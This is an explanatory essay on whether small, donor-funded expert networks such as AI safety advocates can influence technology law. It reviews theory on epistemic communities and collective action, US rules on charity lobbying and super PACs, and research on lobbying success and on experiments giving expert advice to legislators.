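# Can small, donor-backed expert movements shape technology regulation?

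## What is a donor-backed expert movement, and how could it influence a law?

A donor-backed expert movement is a network of specialists and their organisations that tries to change public policy mainly through knowledge and access to officials. It has no mass membership and depends on donations from a few wealthy people or foundations. Scientists, lawyers and policy analysts have run campaigns of roughly this kind on nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and the ozone layer. The case considered here is AI safety advocacy, in which researchers and policy specialists press governments to require testing, disclosure and other safeguards from the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A small number of philanthropists, several of whom made their fortunes in technology, pay for much of this work.

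In a donor-backed expert movement, a few hundred specialists ask the state to restrain a rich industry. They can offer a legislator hardly any votes, and their success would not earn any company money to spend on the campaign. But their donors may be very rich, so their influence depends a good deal on how far money can make up for the lack of votes.

### How it differs from other groups

Sociologists who study movements would mostly leave donor-backed expert networks out of their subject. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) defines a political movement as one that seeks change through the state "by mobilizing regular citizens for sustained political action". It counts lobbying, lawsuits and press conferences as movement tactics, along with marches, so an expert movement may do much the same things from day to day as a mass movement, but without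 large numbers of people. The review also reports recent research suggesting that a movement needs high mobilisation to gain political influence. It is unclear whether this applies to a network that never tried to mobilise anyone.

A business lobby also has few members and employs many specialists, but firms fund it from revenue that a regulation would affect. A think tank is a single organisation that produces policy research, often on many subjects. Several think tanks may belong to one expert movement if they work towards the same policy.

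Political scientists have a stricter term for experts with a common aim. An epistemic community, as Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defines it, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging whether a claim is valid
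- a common policy project

Haas's test for telling an epistemic community from an interest group is whether its members would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs. An interest group would carry on. In his example of whaling, the biologists who studied whales formed an epistemic community, the managers of the whaling industry were an economic interest group, and the environmentalists were a lobbying coalition with a cause.

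Whether an expert movement passes this test depends largely on whether its expertise is "recognised", since a group cannot confer authority on itself. A movement whose causal claims are disputed by other specialists has expertise but lacks the standing Haas had in mind. Research on epistemic communities is also thinner than the concept's fame suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later studies looked only at groups of scientists and at single cases, although Haas had expressly included economists, engineers and other professions.

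A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that promotes a policy idea and waits for a chance to get it passed. The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the term in the 1980s. Mintrom's *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* quotes his description of their defining trait, a willingness to invest "time, energy, reputation, and sometimes money" in the hope of a future return. They may work inside or outside government, and they seldom work alone. Mintrom cites a study of school choice in Minnesota, where outsiders who had the ideas worked with experienced legislators who knew the procedure. Haas insists that members of an epistemic community are more than entrepreneurs, because their shared beliefs limit what they are willing to advise. An expert movement usually needs both sorts of people, and they can disagree about whether to accept a deal.

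### One bill, four stages

Lawmaking is a long process, so "influence" can mean several things. Amenta and colleagues recommend dividing the process into four policy stages: agenda-setting, drafting (which they call legislative content), passage and implementation. To see why, suppose some biologists want their state to pass a bill requiring companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check each order for sequences from dangerous viruses.

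At first, no legislator has heard of the trade. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) starts from the fact that only some problems reach a government's agenda, and some of those never lead to a policy. To draw attention to the trade, the biologists might order harmless fragments of a virus from twenty firms and publish how many shipped them without asking any questions. Haas notes that experts' findings can themselves be the shock that makes officials look for help. If a laboratory accident provides the shock instead, the biologists contribute by having a proposal ready that week. They have no protesters, though, and according to Amenta and colleagues, protest has the most effect at this agenda-setting stage.

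Then a senator agrees to sponsor a bill, and an aide with no training in biology has ten days to write it. The biologists are a great help here because they can spot loopholes. If the text covers only orders longer than 200 letters of genetic code, a buyer can order shorter pieces and join them. If it covers only firms based in the state, buyers will order from elsewhere. Whether the law has any effect depends on these clauses, which few voters will read. Experts also narrow politicians' choices by telling the sponsor which options would not work.

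Getting a bill passed is harder for these movements. When the industry tells the committee that screening will ruin small firms, a biologist can testify on what screening costs per order and tell the sponsor which amendments would be harmless and which would make the bill ineffective. But some members will want to know who in their district cares about the bill, and hardly anyone does.

If the bill passes, the state health department must publish and update the list of forbidden sequences and find inspectors. A biologist who takes a job in the department may end up writing the list. Haas sees such posts as the way an expert community makes its influence last, and Amenta and colleagues likewise treat appointments to state positions as a route to policy gains. If the department misses its deadline, a lawsuit might force it to act.

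The biologists could therefore be responsible for most of what the law does, even though an accident, not their work, put the subject on the agenda. They could also get credit for a law whose operative provisions the industry wrote.

This example uses five channels of influence: information, drafting, staff placement, litigation and publicity. Election money is the sixth. Information probably comes first, because the others depend on it. *Issue Advocacy and Interest-Group Influence* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2001) describes advocacy as making arguments that others cannot ignore, and observes that officials are unlikely to back a policy they know will fail. According to Haas, some politicians consult experts to justify what they have already decided and to have someone share the blame if it goes wrong. He adds that experts consulted for these reasons sometimes get their own way anyway.

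### What US law permits

In the United States, an advocacy group's legal form determines which of these channels it can use. The main forms are the charity (501(c)(3) in the tax code), the social welfare organisation (501(c)(4)) and the super PAC.

| | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Social welfare organisation, 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and advice to agencies | Yes | Yes | Not its business |
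| Lobbying on bills | Limited | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Not its business |
| Election campaigns | None | Yes, if not the primary activity | Unlimited, if independent of candidates |
| Donors' names public | Generally no | Generally no | Yes |
| Donor can deduct the gift from taxable income | Yes | Generally no | No |

Charities can do only limited lobbying, but tax law defines lobbying narrowly. According to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2024), it covers attempts to influence legislation, whether by contacting legislators or by urging the public to do so. It generally excludes nonpartisan research, testimony that a legislature has officially requested, and contact with agencies or courts on matters other than legislation. A charity can therefore publish the study of the twenty DNA firms, answer the committee's questions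 and advise the health department on its list. It can also suggest a candidate for a post there, although urging senators to confirm a federal nominee appears to count as lobbying.

A charity can choose to have the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, measure its spending on lobbying itself against a fixed scale. The limit, set out in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, starts at 20 per cent of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its purposes and falls by steps to 5 per cent of everything above $1.5 million. A charity with a budget of $3 million may therefore spend $300,000 a year on lobbying, of which no more than a quarter, or $75,000, may go on appeals to the public (Political Law Briefing, 2026). The limit stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches with a budget of $17 million, so a very large charity may spend only a small share of its budget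 on lobbying. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it does so persistently.

Few charities make this choice. Chung cites a 2012 estimate that under 2 per cent of eligible charities do. The rest follow a vaguer rule that lobbying must form "no substantial part" of their activities. Private foundations, which rich donors usually give through, are not allowed to use the scale and pay tax on what they spend on lobbying. Congress wrote the original limit in 1934, apparently because it was uneasy that donors could deduct gifts to groups that lobbied. In the debate, one senator objected to deductions for donations with "selfish" motives but worried that the clause would also affect donations made for unselfish reasons.

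These limits do not apply to a social welfare organisation. It can spend its whole budget on lobbying, and it can take part in elections if that is not its primary activity, though the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* describes considerable uncertainty about how to measure this. Because of these looser rules, advocacy networks often run one alongside a charity. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It can pay for advertisements praising the senator who sponsored the DNA bill, but it cannot give money to her campaign, and it must disclose its donors. The same person may lawfully fund a charity, a social welfare organisation and a super PAC.

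### Why the public seldom organises, and what a donor changes

A safer technology would benefit millions of people, but they do not pay for their own advocates. The economist Olson (1965) gives the classic explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action*. The book is about collective goods, which everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to obtain them.

In an invented example, a rule is worth $100 to each of a million people and the campaign for it costs $1 million, so together they would gain a hundred times what they spent. But one person's $10 makes no visible difference, and that person will benefit from the rule anyway if the others pay, so self-interested members all keep their $10. If the rule would also cost an industry of five firms $100 million, split evenly, each firm would lose $20 million, and any one of them would gain by paying for a $1 million counter-campaign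 alone. In general, a member who gets a share *s* of the total benefit *V* has reason to pay the whole cost *C* if *sV* is greater than *C*. Olson calls a group with at least one such member "privileged", and a large group in which no single contribution is noticeable "latent".

Large groups are also harder to organise because finding people, bargaining with them and running an office all cost more as the group grows. Olson thinks large groups need compulsion or some private benefit to members. Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits, and its lobbying power was a by-product. He points to an index of lobbies from the late 1940s in which 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business. In his account, single industries are small groups and lobby well on their own affairs, but business as a whole is a latent group with a poor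 record of stopping broad social legislation. Technology regulation often falls on a few large firms, so its advocates often face the kind of small group that lobbies well.

A rich donor who pays the whole bill removes the need to recruit a million people and stop them from free-riding. Olson's theory does not really explain why the donor would pay, and he conceded that it gives little insight into philanthropic lobbies, where motives are mixed and obscure. He did allow in a footnote that people who expect an infinite benefit, such as a utopia, might rationally contribute even as one among millions. The same reasoning would apply to someone who believed that a gift might help avert an enormous catastrophe.

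Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, showed how common this solution is by surveying 564 national associations in 1980 and 1981. Among citizen groups, which anyone could join whatever their occupation, 89 per cent had received outside money to get started, compared with 34 per cent of groups from the profit-making sector. Members' dues supplied only 36 per cent of the citizen groups' revenue. Private individuals were much more willing than foundations or government agencies to be the sole backer of an untried organisation. Walker could count only groups that had survived, and he excluded research centres and public interest law firms because they had no members. Such organisations make up much of an expert movement, so his figures may well understate its dependence on patrons.

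A group that depends on a donor can collapse quickly when the money stops. Students for a Democratic Society, a radical American student group, had over 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966, but its main income came from car workers' union grants. When the union stopped paying, Walker writes, the group's staff and organisational centre collapsed almost at once.

A donor can pay for researchers, lawyers and, through a super PAC, advertisements in a senator's state, but this money does not create constituents who will vote on the issue. Amenta and colleagues note that officials' willingness to help a movement's constituents often depends on electoral considerations. The senator with the DNA bill may have an excellent text and the support of a well-funded group, but hear about the bill from no one in the state except the firms.

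## How often do campaigns change policy, and how can anyone tell?

There seems to be no count of how often expert movements succeed. The closest comparisons that researchers have studied are mass movements and Washington lobbies. About 70 per cent of the movements in published studies had a strong or moderate influence on policy. In a random sample of issues that Washington lobbyists were working on, policy did not change on about 60 per cent of them over four years. The two figures measure different things, and much of the gap may come from how the researchers chose their cases.

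### The movements that scholars study

The 70 per cent figure comes from Amenta and colleagues, who reviewed articles on movements' political effects published between 2001 and 2009 in the four leading sociology journals and *Mobilization*, a specialist journal. The 45 articles covered 54 movements or movement organisations. Influence was strong in 18 cases, moderate in 20, weak in 12, absent in three and negative in one. The negative case was the Ku Klux Klan, whose us-against-them message helped it recruit but hurt it at elections.

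Larger movements had more influence. Of 24 analyses of the three most prominent American movements (labour, black civil rights and feminism), only three found weak influence or none, or 12.5 per cent. Of the other 30 analyses, 43 per cent found weak, absent or negative influence. None of the 54 analyses covered an expert movement, but an expert network without members presumably has more in common with the smaller movements.

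Forty of the 54 analyses covered a single policy, so a positive result doesn't necessarily mean that a movement advanced the rest of its programme. In 47 of the 50 cases with a positive effect, the size of the effect also depended on another factor, most often which party was in power.

Some policies seem to resist movements in general:

- those tied to the lasting social divisions around which a country's politics is organised
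- those with a great deal of money or political power at stake
- military matters
- those on which public opinion is already very strong

A movement is more likely to meet powerful opponents, inside and outside the state, when an issue involves a lot of money or the military. Expert movements often take up such issues, including strict rules for rich industries and arms control, on which much larger movements have struggled. They may have an advantage on obscure technical questions, where public opinion is weak.

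A movement's chances also depend on how much it wants to change. Amenta and colleagues think a movement seeking far-reaching national change in the United States probably needs a favourable party in power, an issue already on the agenda, high mobilisation, credible claims and a plausible way to punish opponents at elections. Smaller gains, such as getting an issue onto the agenda or adding to an existing policy, seem to require few of these conditions. An expert movement would therefore probably be better at amending laws than at overhauling them, unless it finds a substitute for mobilisation.

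A large membership can also cause problems. The Townsend Plan, an American campaign for old-age pensions, quickly gained almost a million members in 1934 but could not present coherent testimony to Congress. Its promise of $200 a month attracted elderly supporters, but opponents then used the figure to turn the public against the more modest bill the campaign sponsored. Experts would probably have avoided both mistakes, but they would not have attracted as many members.

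### How selection can inflate success

Scholars tend to study movements they have heard of, and they are more likely to have heard of those that achieved something. Of the 54 movements in the review, 31 belonged to five of the six American movement families that received the most newspaper coverage in the twentieth century.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 campaigns, or 5 per cent, had any influence, and that scholars study 80 per cent of the influential campaigns and 2 per cent of the others. The literature then contains 40 campaigns that had influence and 19 that did not. A reviewer who made no mistakes would report that 68 per cent of the campaigns studied were influential.

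In general, if scholars are *k* times as likely to study an influential campaign as one without influence, the odds of influence among the studied campaigns are *k* times the true odds. In the example, the true odds are 50 to 950, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 40 gives 2.1, which corresponds to 68 per cent. Nobody has shown that the real preference is close to 40 to one. But if 30 per cent of campaigns truly had a strong or moderate influence, a preference of between five and six to one would produce the 70 per cent in the published studies.

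Search methods can add to the problem. Galego, in *Social Movements' Influence on Public Policy*, looked for studies that mentioned social movements, public policy and some form of the word "influence" in the title or abstract. Of the 146 results, 35 studies met the criteria, covering 76 cases in 17 countries and at international level. Galego concludes that movements did best when they combined direct action, such as litigation or mobilisation, with pressure through intermediaries such as hired lobbyists. That may be right, but the search may have missed studies of movements that achieved nothing, because their abstracts might well not mention "influence". In 20 of the 76 cases, all from one paper on environmental litigation in Europe, the source gave no specific goal to measure success against.

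Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest, surveyed 120 academics, mostly sociologists and political scientists. They blamed movements' failures mainly on infighting and, close behind it, a lack of clear political objectives. Among organisational strengths, they most valued the ability to grow quickly in response to outside events. Most also rated disruptive nonviolent tactics highly, which would be awkward for an expert movement. Social Change Lab had picked about 100 academics whose papers it thought good or who edited leading journals, and asked them to pass the survey on to colleagues. Their answers are informed opinions, but these experts learned much of what they know from the same literature, which over-represents famous movements.

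### What happened to 98 random issues

The obvious remedy is to choose cases without regard to how they ended. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) did this in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, following 98 issues on which people were lobbying the US federal government from 1999 to 2002. The team identified 2,221 important participants, about 40 per cent of whom were government officials, and grouped them into 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome. Baumgartner's 2008 lecture on the project, *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, gives many of the details.

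| Change in policy | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 issues | 58 issues |
| Modest | 13 issues | 13 issues |
| Significant | 17 issues | 27 issues |

Policy stayed the same on 58 issues and changed on the other 40, where the changes tended to be large. The 58 issues without change were only partly lobbying failures, though they are often described that way. Of the 214 sides, 84 were defending existing policy, so they won if nothing changed. Lobbying also didn't necessarily cause the changes on the other 40 issues. The study measured whether people got what they wanted, which is easier to establish than whether they caused the outcome.

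Many proposals failed for lack of attention. Miller-McCune's *K Street and the Status Quo* (2010), a magazine feature based on interviews with the researchers, reports that this was a problem for 42 of the 98 issues. One was a proposal to fund hearing tests for newborns, which had no active opponents. Forty-seven issues never reached a floor vote in either chamber. Attempts to change how policymakers saw an issue succeeded in only four cases, because the officials and lobbyists who specialise in a subject have already heard most of the arguments. This is discouraging for experts who hope to win by explaining a problem better, though the researchers thought new evidence or circumstances could still make a difference.

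Whether change on 40 per cent of issues is a lot depends on the comparison. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, considers it an excellent record given how hard it is to get anything done in Washington. Members of Congress introduce about 8,000 bills in a typical two-year term and pass about 400, or 5 per cent, although a single issue can give rise to many bills. The 40 per cent figure also covers only four years. In Derewicz's *In the lobbies of congress, money matters*, a university magazine article, Baumgartner says that ten or twenty years might have shown a lot more change. Members of the original team have since returned to the same issues. The abstract of Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues' *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* includes the questions of whether the winners are still the winners and whether business has gained ground on citizen groups, but no results.

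### Why money predicted so little

In Baumgartner's figures, the side with more money won about half the time. The side that gave more in campaign contributions won 50 per cent of the time, and the side that spent more on lobbying won 52 per cent. An index combining the various measures of a side's resources had a correlation of only 0.08 with success. The square of that correlation is less than 0.01, so by this measure resources explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

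The side with more members also won half the time. This is weak evidence that a movement without members can succeed, because membership size is a poor guide to how many people would write to their senator about a particular bill.

Part of the explanation is that rich groups often lobbied alongside poor ones. Everyone on a side gets the same outcome, so if both sides include rich and poor groups, a group's wealth cannot predict whether it wins. A strong campaign also tends to attract strong opponents. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance of resources, and Derewicz reports that the richer side won most of those.

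Baumgartner adds an argument about what the study could have detected. Suppose that policy simply reflects the balance of power plus some random influences:

policy = power + chance

It follows that:

change in policy = change in power + chance

The balance of power may hardly change over a few years. If so, changes in policy during that time will be close to random, even though power almost completely determines policy.

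An industry might use its influence to keep a tax at 10 per cent when it would otherwise be 50. Over the next four years, the rate might rise to 11 or fall to 9 for reasons unconnected with lobbying. A researcher who looked only at these changes would conclude that the industry had no influence, even though its influence kept the rate roughly 40 percentage points lower every year. Baumgartner says in Miller-McCune's article that if the wealthy really wanted something, "they probably already have it".

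Existing policy reflects the power of established industries, but not that of a newly funded expert movement that did not exist when legislators wrote the policy. The movement's donors change the balance of power, and Baumgartner expects such new interests to change policy, though only in the long term. So the weak link between money and success among mostly established lobbies does not show that new money would be wasted, but it does suggest that donors should not expect quick results.

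Money also had some effect once the researchers took other factors into account, especially for defenders of existing policy. Their statistical model compared a side with a poor resource position relative to its opponents (the 20th percentile) and one with a good position (the 80th):

| | Chance of success, poor resource position | Chance of success, good resource position |
|---|---|---|
| Defending existing policy | 76% | 94% |
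| Seeking change | 17% | 32% |

These chances apply after two years; after four, those seeking change no longer had an advantage. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a review of the evidence, likewise gives a 70 per cent probability that a dollar spent against a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent for one. An expert movement that wants new regulation usually has to spend more to win it than its opponents have to spend to block it.

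Having allies in government predicted success better than money did. On the 23 issues where the comparison was possible, the side with more high-level government allies won 78 per cent of the time. Defenders of existing policy had an estimated 88 per cent chance of success after two years when the president's administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 per cent chance when it was. Some of this correlation may arise because officials have reason to join a side that already looks likely to win. But it is somewhat encouraging for small movements, because one well-placed ally may help them more than a large budget would.

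### Does the random sample understate money?

Craig Holman, a lobbyist for the consumer group Public Citizen, thinks the researchers misjudged the role of money. He told Miller-McCune that corporations succeed about 20 per cent of the time and his own group, which has $3 million a year for lobbying, about 5 per cent. These figures are his impressions, but he also identified a limit of the sample. Public Citizen wants a single public health insurer for everyone but does not lobby for it because it expects to lose. A random sample of issues being lobbied on leaves out the causes that groups have given up on, which are likely to have the most powerful opponents.

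Money can also work indirectly. Democratic Audit's *For lobbyists, money doesn’t buy policy* (2013) describes a study of nearly 800 lobbyists and 77 issues, which found that money alone did not make an organisation more successful. But richer organisations tended to use certain tactics and have certain traits, some of which were associated with greater success. If money pays for effective tactics, a comparison that holds tactics constant will miss part of money's effect. The study was not presented as proof of causation.

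A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the study's 98 issues were weighted towards Congress, although perhaps half involved an agency official. The review contrasts the study with Marcus Ethridge's book *The Case for Gridlock*, which argues that organised interests have more influence over agencies than over Congress because the general public is not organised. If this is right, funded experts who take part in agency decisions might do better there than the study suggests, and so might the industry they want to regulate.

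The best-known contrary evidence comes from the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They compared government decisions on some 2,000 policy questions with what the public wanted and with the positions of about 30 leading lobbies and ten industries. They concluded that affluent citizens and business groups had substantial influence over policy, while average citizens had little or none. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) compares this result with that of Baumgartner and colleagues and notes that different ways of measuring influence can lead to very different conclusions. Gilens and Page looked at the positions of a few very powerful lobbies, while Baumgartner and colleagues' study of 98 issues compared whole coalitions, most of which contained weaker groups.

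Critics of Gilens and Page have focused on how often rich and average citizens want the same thing. When they agree, no one can tell from the outcome whose wishes counted. A lobby's position may also match the final policy because the lobby chose a position it expected to win. In *Interest group influence on US policy change*, the political scientist Matt Grossmann writes that general studies have definitively shown only small effects that depend on circumstances, often on minor policies. In his reading, studies of lobbying success mostly show that lobbies can stop a change, with much less evidence that they can bring one about.

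### What would have happened anyway?

To tell whether a campaign changed a policy, researchers must compare what happened with what would have happened without the campaign. They cannot observe the latter, known as the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it.

A campaign seldom deserves all of the credit or none. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the gap in the earlier table between 17 and 32 per cent came entirely from resources. Out of 100 well-resourced sides seeking change, 32 would succeed, but 17 of those would have succeeded even if poorly resourced. Resources would account for the other 15 wins, a little under half, and no one could tell which 15. A donor who looked only at successful grants would think the money had about twice the effect it did.

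*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a campaign that would be hard to score by any method. In 1999, telecommunications companies began a new push to abolish a 3 per cent federal tax on phone bills, which Congress introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups supported them, including consumer organisations, and there was no organised opposition. In May 2000 the House of Representatives passed their bill with only two votes against. The Senate postponed it because its leaders had other priorities. Supporters tried attaching it to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next session, the budget surplus that would have paid for the tax cut was gone.

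About six years later, several federal courts ruled that the tax could not legally apply to long-distance calls as companies then billed them, and the government stopped collecting it on those calls. A researcher would have recorded a failure in 2002 and a partial success after the rulings. Neither result would show whether the lobbying had affected the tax.

People can also benefit from a policy that their advocates did little to obtain. Amenta and colleagues cite research on the US Labor Department's affirmative action rules, which covered Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians although the organisations representing them had made little effort to get them included. White ethnic groups sought inclusion but failed. Ranking these organisations by what their constituents received would put them in the wrong order.

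One way to estimate what would have happened without a campaign is to compare many places or periods. A researcher might record where a movement was active and when each US state passed a law, then adjust for other influences such as party control. This works best when there are many similar decisions. It also faces a version of the selection problem, because campaigners choose where to work. If they go where they expect to win, those states will pass more laws even if the campaign has no effect. The comparison can also understate a campaign's effect if campaigners work where conditions favour organising more than influencing policy. This apparently explains why one study in the review found that the women's suffrage movement had no effect in the states where it mobilised.

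Process tracing works better for studying a single law. The researcher reconstructs the sequence of decisions from documents, testimony, news reports and memoirs, and checks whether each step in the supposed causal chain happened. Amenta and colleagues say a convincing claim of influence needs evidence that the movement changed leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes of key legislators, or the speed or nature of implementation.

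Suppose the biologists in the invented example claim to have closed the loophole for short sequences in the bill on screening DNA orders. A researcher would compare a draft from before they met the senator's aide with one from afterwards. The claim is strong if the first draft had the loophole and the second used the exact limit the biologists' memo had proposed. It is weaker if the health department had sent the aide the same advice a week earlier. To show that they got the bill passed, the biologists would need evidence about particular votes, which is harder to find because legislators vote for many reasons and may not give the real ones.

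Researchers using process tracing can therefore credit an expert movement with the wording of a law while attributing its passage to other causes. Holman's work on lobbying reform fits this pattern. For years he could not get anyone in Washington to return his calls about it. Then the lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to fraud and conspiracy to bribe members of Congress, and Holman's phone began ringing constantly. He helped write the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007 and called it a victory "because of Jack Abramoff". By his account, the scandal created the opportunity for reform, and his preparation affected what Congress did with it.

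The usual methods of evaluating a charity are of limited use for advocacy groups. A charity that distributes malaria nets can give them to some villages and not others, compare the number of malaria cases, and repeat the test elsewhere. An advocacy group may have one chance at a law in ten years, and its opponents watch and adapt, so a tactic that worked once may not work again. If a donor rewards the group for meetings held or reports published, it can produce plenty of both without affecting policy. If the donor waits for a law, years may pass without any sign of whether the work is useful. Defensive work is even harder to assess, because a group that prevents a bad bill from appearing has no visible result to show.

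The people who know most about a campaign are often poor judges of its effect. Advocates want further grants, donors would like to believe their money mattered, and a politician may thank a group for help that made no difference. Opponents have reason to exaggerate the campaign's power, because a story about a few rich donors controlling policy can help them raise money. Dated drafts and records of what officials intended before the campaign reached them are usually better evidence than these people's recollections.

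## Does expert advice change what legislators do?

Expert advice can change what officials do, but the clearest examples involve a cheap policy and the wording of bills. In four experiments, lobbyists who offered expert information won no measurable support from legislators. These findings are easier to interpret than most evidence on campaigns because researchers chose at random who would receive the advice, so the officials who didn't receive it indicate what the others would have done without it.

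### Clicks and posts

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who direct a laboratory on AI governance at Purdue University, worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator received one of six versions, assigned at random. Some versions gave expert information about AI with a fact sheet. Others told a story, such as Robert Williams's wrongful arrest because of facial recognition software. A control message described the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material and who clicked to register for a webinar or attended it.

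Stories raised engagement by about 30 per cent over the control message, and expert information did just as well. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the control message, about 13 in 100 would have responded to a story. Messages about ethical harms worked as well as those about economic competition among legislators in both parties.

Clicks and webinar attendance measure only attention, and a legislator who attends a webinar on AI may still oppose bills to regulate it. The effect of a message may also depend on who reads it. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022), a similar trial on mental health and related topics, found that Democrats and Republicans responded differently to the same additions to a message.

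In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) tested whether emailing research to legislators changed what they said in public. Over about a year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers emailed up to 75 short summaries of research to each of 3,034 state legislators on health committees, and none to another 1,016. Those who were sent the emails published 24 per cent more social media posts that mentioned COVID-19 and used research language than those who were not. The team estimated that this came to 789 extra posts over 16 months, or about one for every four legislators emailed. The team found the posts by searching for set phrases and did not check whether they got the research right.

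### What the word "donor" buys

A meeting takes more of an office's time than a click does. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, to meet some of its local supporters about a bill to ban a chemical. All the supporters were campaign donors. Kalla and Broockman (2016, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*) had the group describe them as donors in a randomly chosen third of its requests and as constituents in the rest.

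When the email mentioned donors, 12.5 per cent of offices (eight of 64) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 per cent (three of 127) when it mentioned constituents. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but its exact size is uncertain because so few offices made such an offer. The share of offices offering any meeting was similar, at 48 and 43 per cent. Mentioning donors therefore seems to have led offices to offer meetings with more senior people.

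It is unclear whether the senior meetings affected policy. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, and the share was the same in each group. Kalla and Broockman say nine is too few to reveal much. There is also some contrary evidence on access. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how local governments in five states handled freedom of information requests and found no sign of favouritism towards donors. But officials have a legal duty to answer such requests, whereas a member of Congress can decline a meeting.

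An expert movement might find CREDO's method hard to copy, because CREDO had about a dozen donors in each district, while a movement with a few very rich funders has hardly any in most districts. But CREDO's emails never said that the donors had given to the legislator being contacted. Politicians might therefore listen to a known donor even if he has never supported them.

### Mayors who adopted a policy

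The best evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with an association of local governments at a convention attended by 1,818 mayors from their sample. They randomly chose 881 of these mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Fifteen to 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters.

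About 32 per cent of the municipalities in the control group were. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points, or about a third. Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended, however, so the effect of an invitation was smaller. If the invitation made no difference to mayors who stayed away, then:

effect of inviting = share who attend × effect of attending = 0.379 × 10 ≈ 3.8 points

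For every 100 mayors invited, about four more municipalities adopted the letters, which is still a very good result for a 45-minute talk. Mayors who could not stand for re-election were as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, which suggests that winning votes was not their main motive.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 local officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see the results. Most changed their beliefs after reading the findings, but about a quarter did not.

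Reminder letters are among the easiest policies for an adviser to get adopted. They are cheap and bring in money, a mayor can introduce them without assembling a majority, and no industry stood to lose from them. The researchers also acknowledge that the mayors may have responded more to the recommendation itself than to the evidence behind it.

Members of Congress have less power to act alone, but advice can still affect what they write. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues) reports a 2019 trial with 96 congressional offices. Trial staff asked the treated offices what they needed to know about child and family policy and arranged meetings with suitable researchers. The other offices received publicly available research materials. Over six months, 23 per cent more of the treated offices introduced bills containing research language, such as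 references to scientific findings or calls for new studies. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023) reports similar results for bills on substance abuse and human trafficking, and in state legislatures.

This trial shows experts affecting how bills are drafted, which is where they have most to offer. But a bill that calls for a study is not necessarily a better bill, and most bills never become law. The researchers also did no lobbying, which may have made offices more willing to trust them.

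### When a lobbyist brings the facts

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures, in which three lobbyists gave policy information to randomly chosen legislators. The last column below shows the legislators who received it.

| Experiment | Lobbyist and method | Sign of support | Control group | Lobbied group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
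| 2016, southern state | Veterans' advocate, in person | Cosponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| 2016, northern state | College lobbyist, by email | Tweeting | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 2017, northern state | Same lobbyist, by email and post | Tweeting | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 2018, northern state | Head of a college association, by email | Tweeting | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The northern experiments are fairly weak evidence, because so few legislators tweeted that a small effect would have been hard to detect. In two of them, the control group also received the request to tweet, so these tested only the effect of adding a page of research to the request.

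The southern experiment is more informative. The advocate, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well, met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. After adjusting for which bills he discussed, Camp and colleagues estimate that he reduced support by 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −5 to +3 points, so a large increase in support is unlikely.

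A nonpartisan member of the legislature's staff gave other legislators the same information. They cosponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills he briefed them on, compared with 16.3 per cent in the control group, but by chance he had received more than his share of two bills that were already popular. Adjusted for this imbalance, the effect was 4 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, which is not statistically significant. The conclusion that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists therefore rests largely on an earlier trial with the same staffer, in which similar briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 points.

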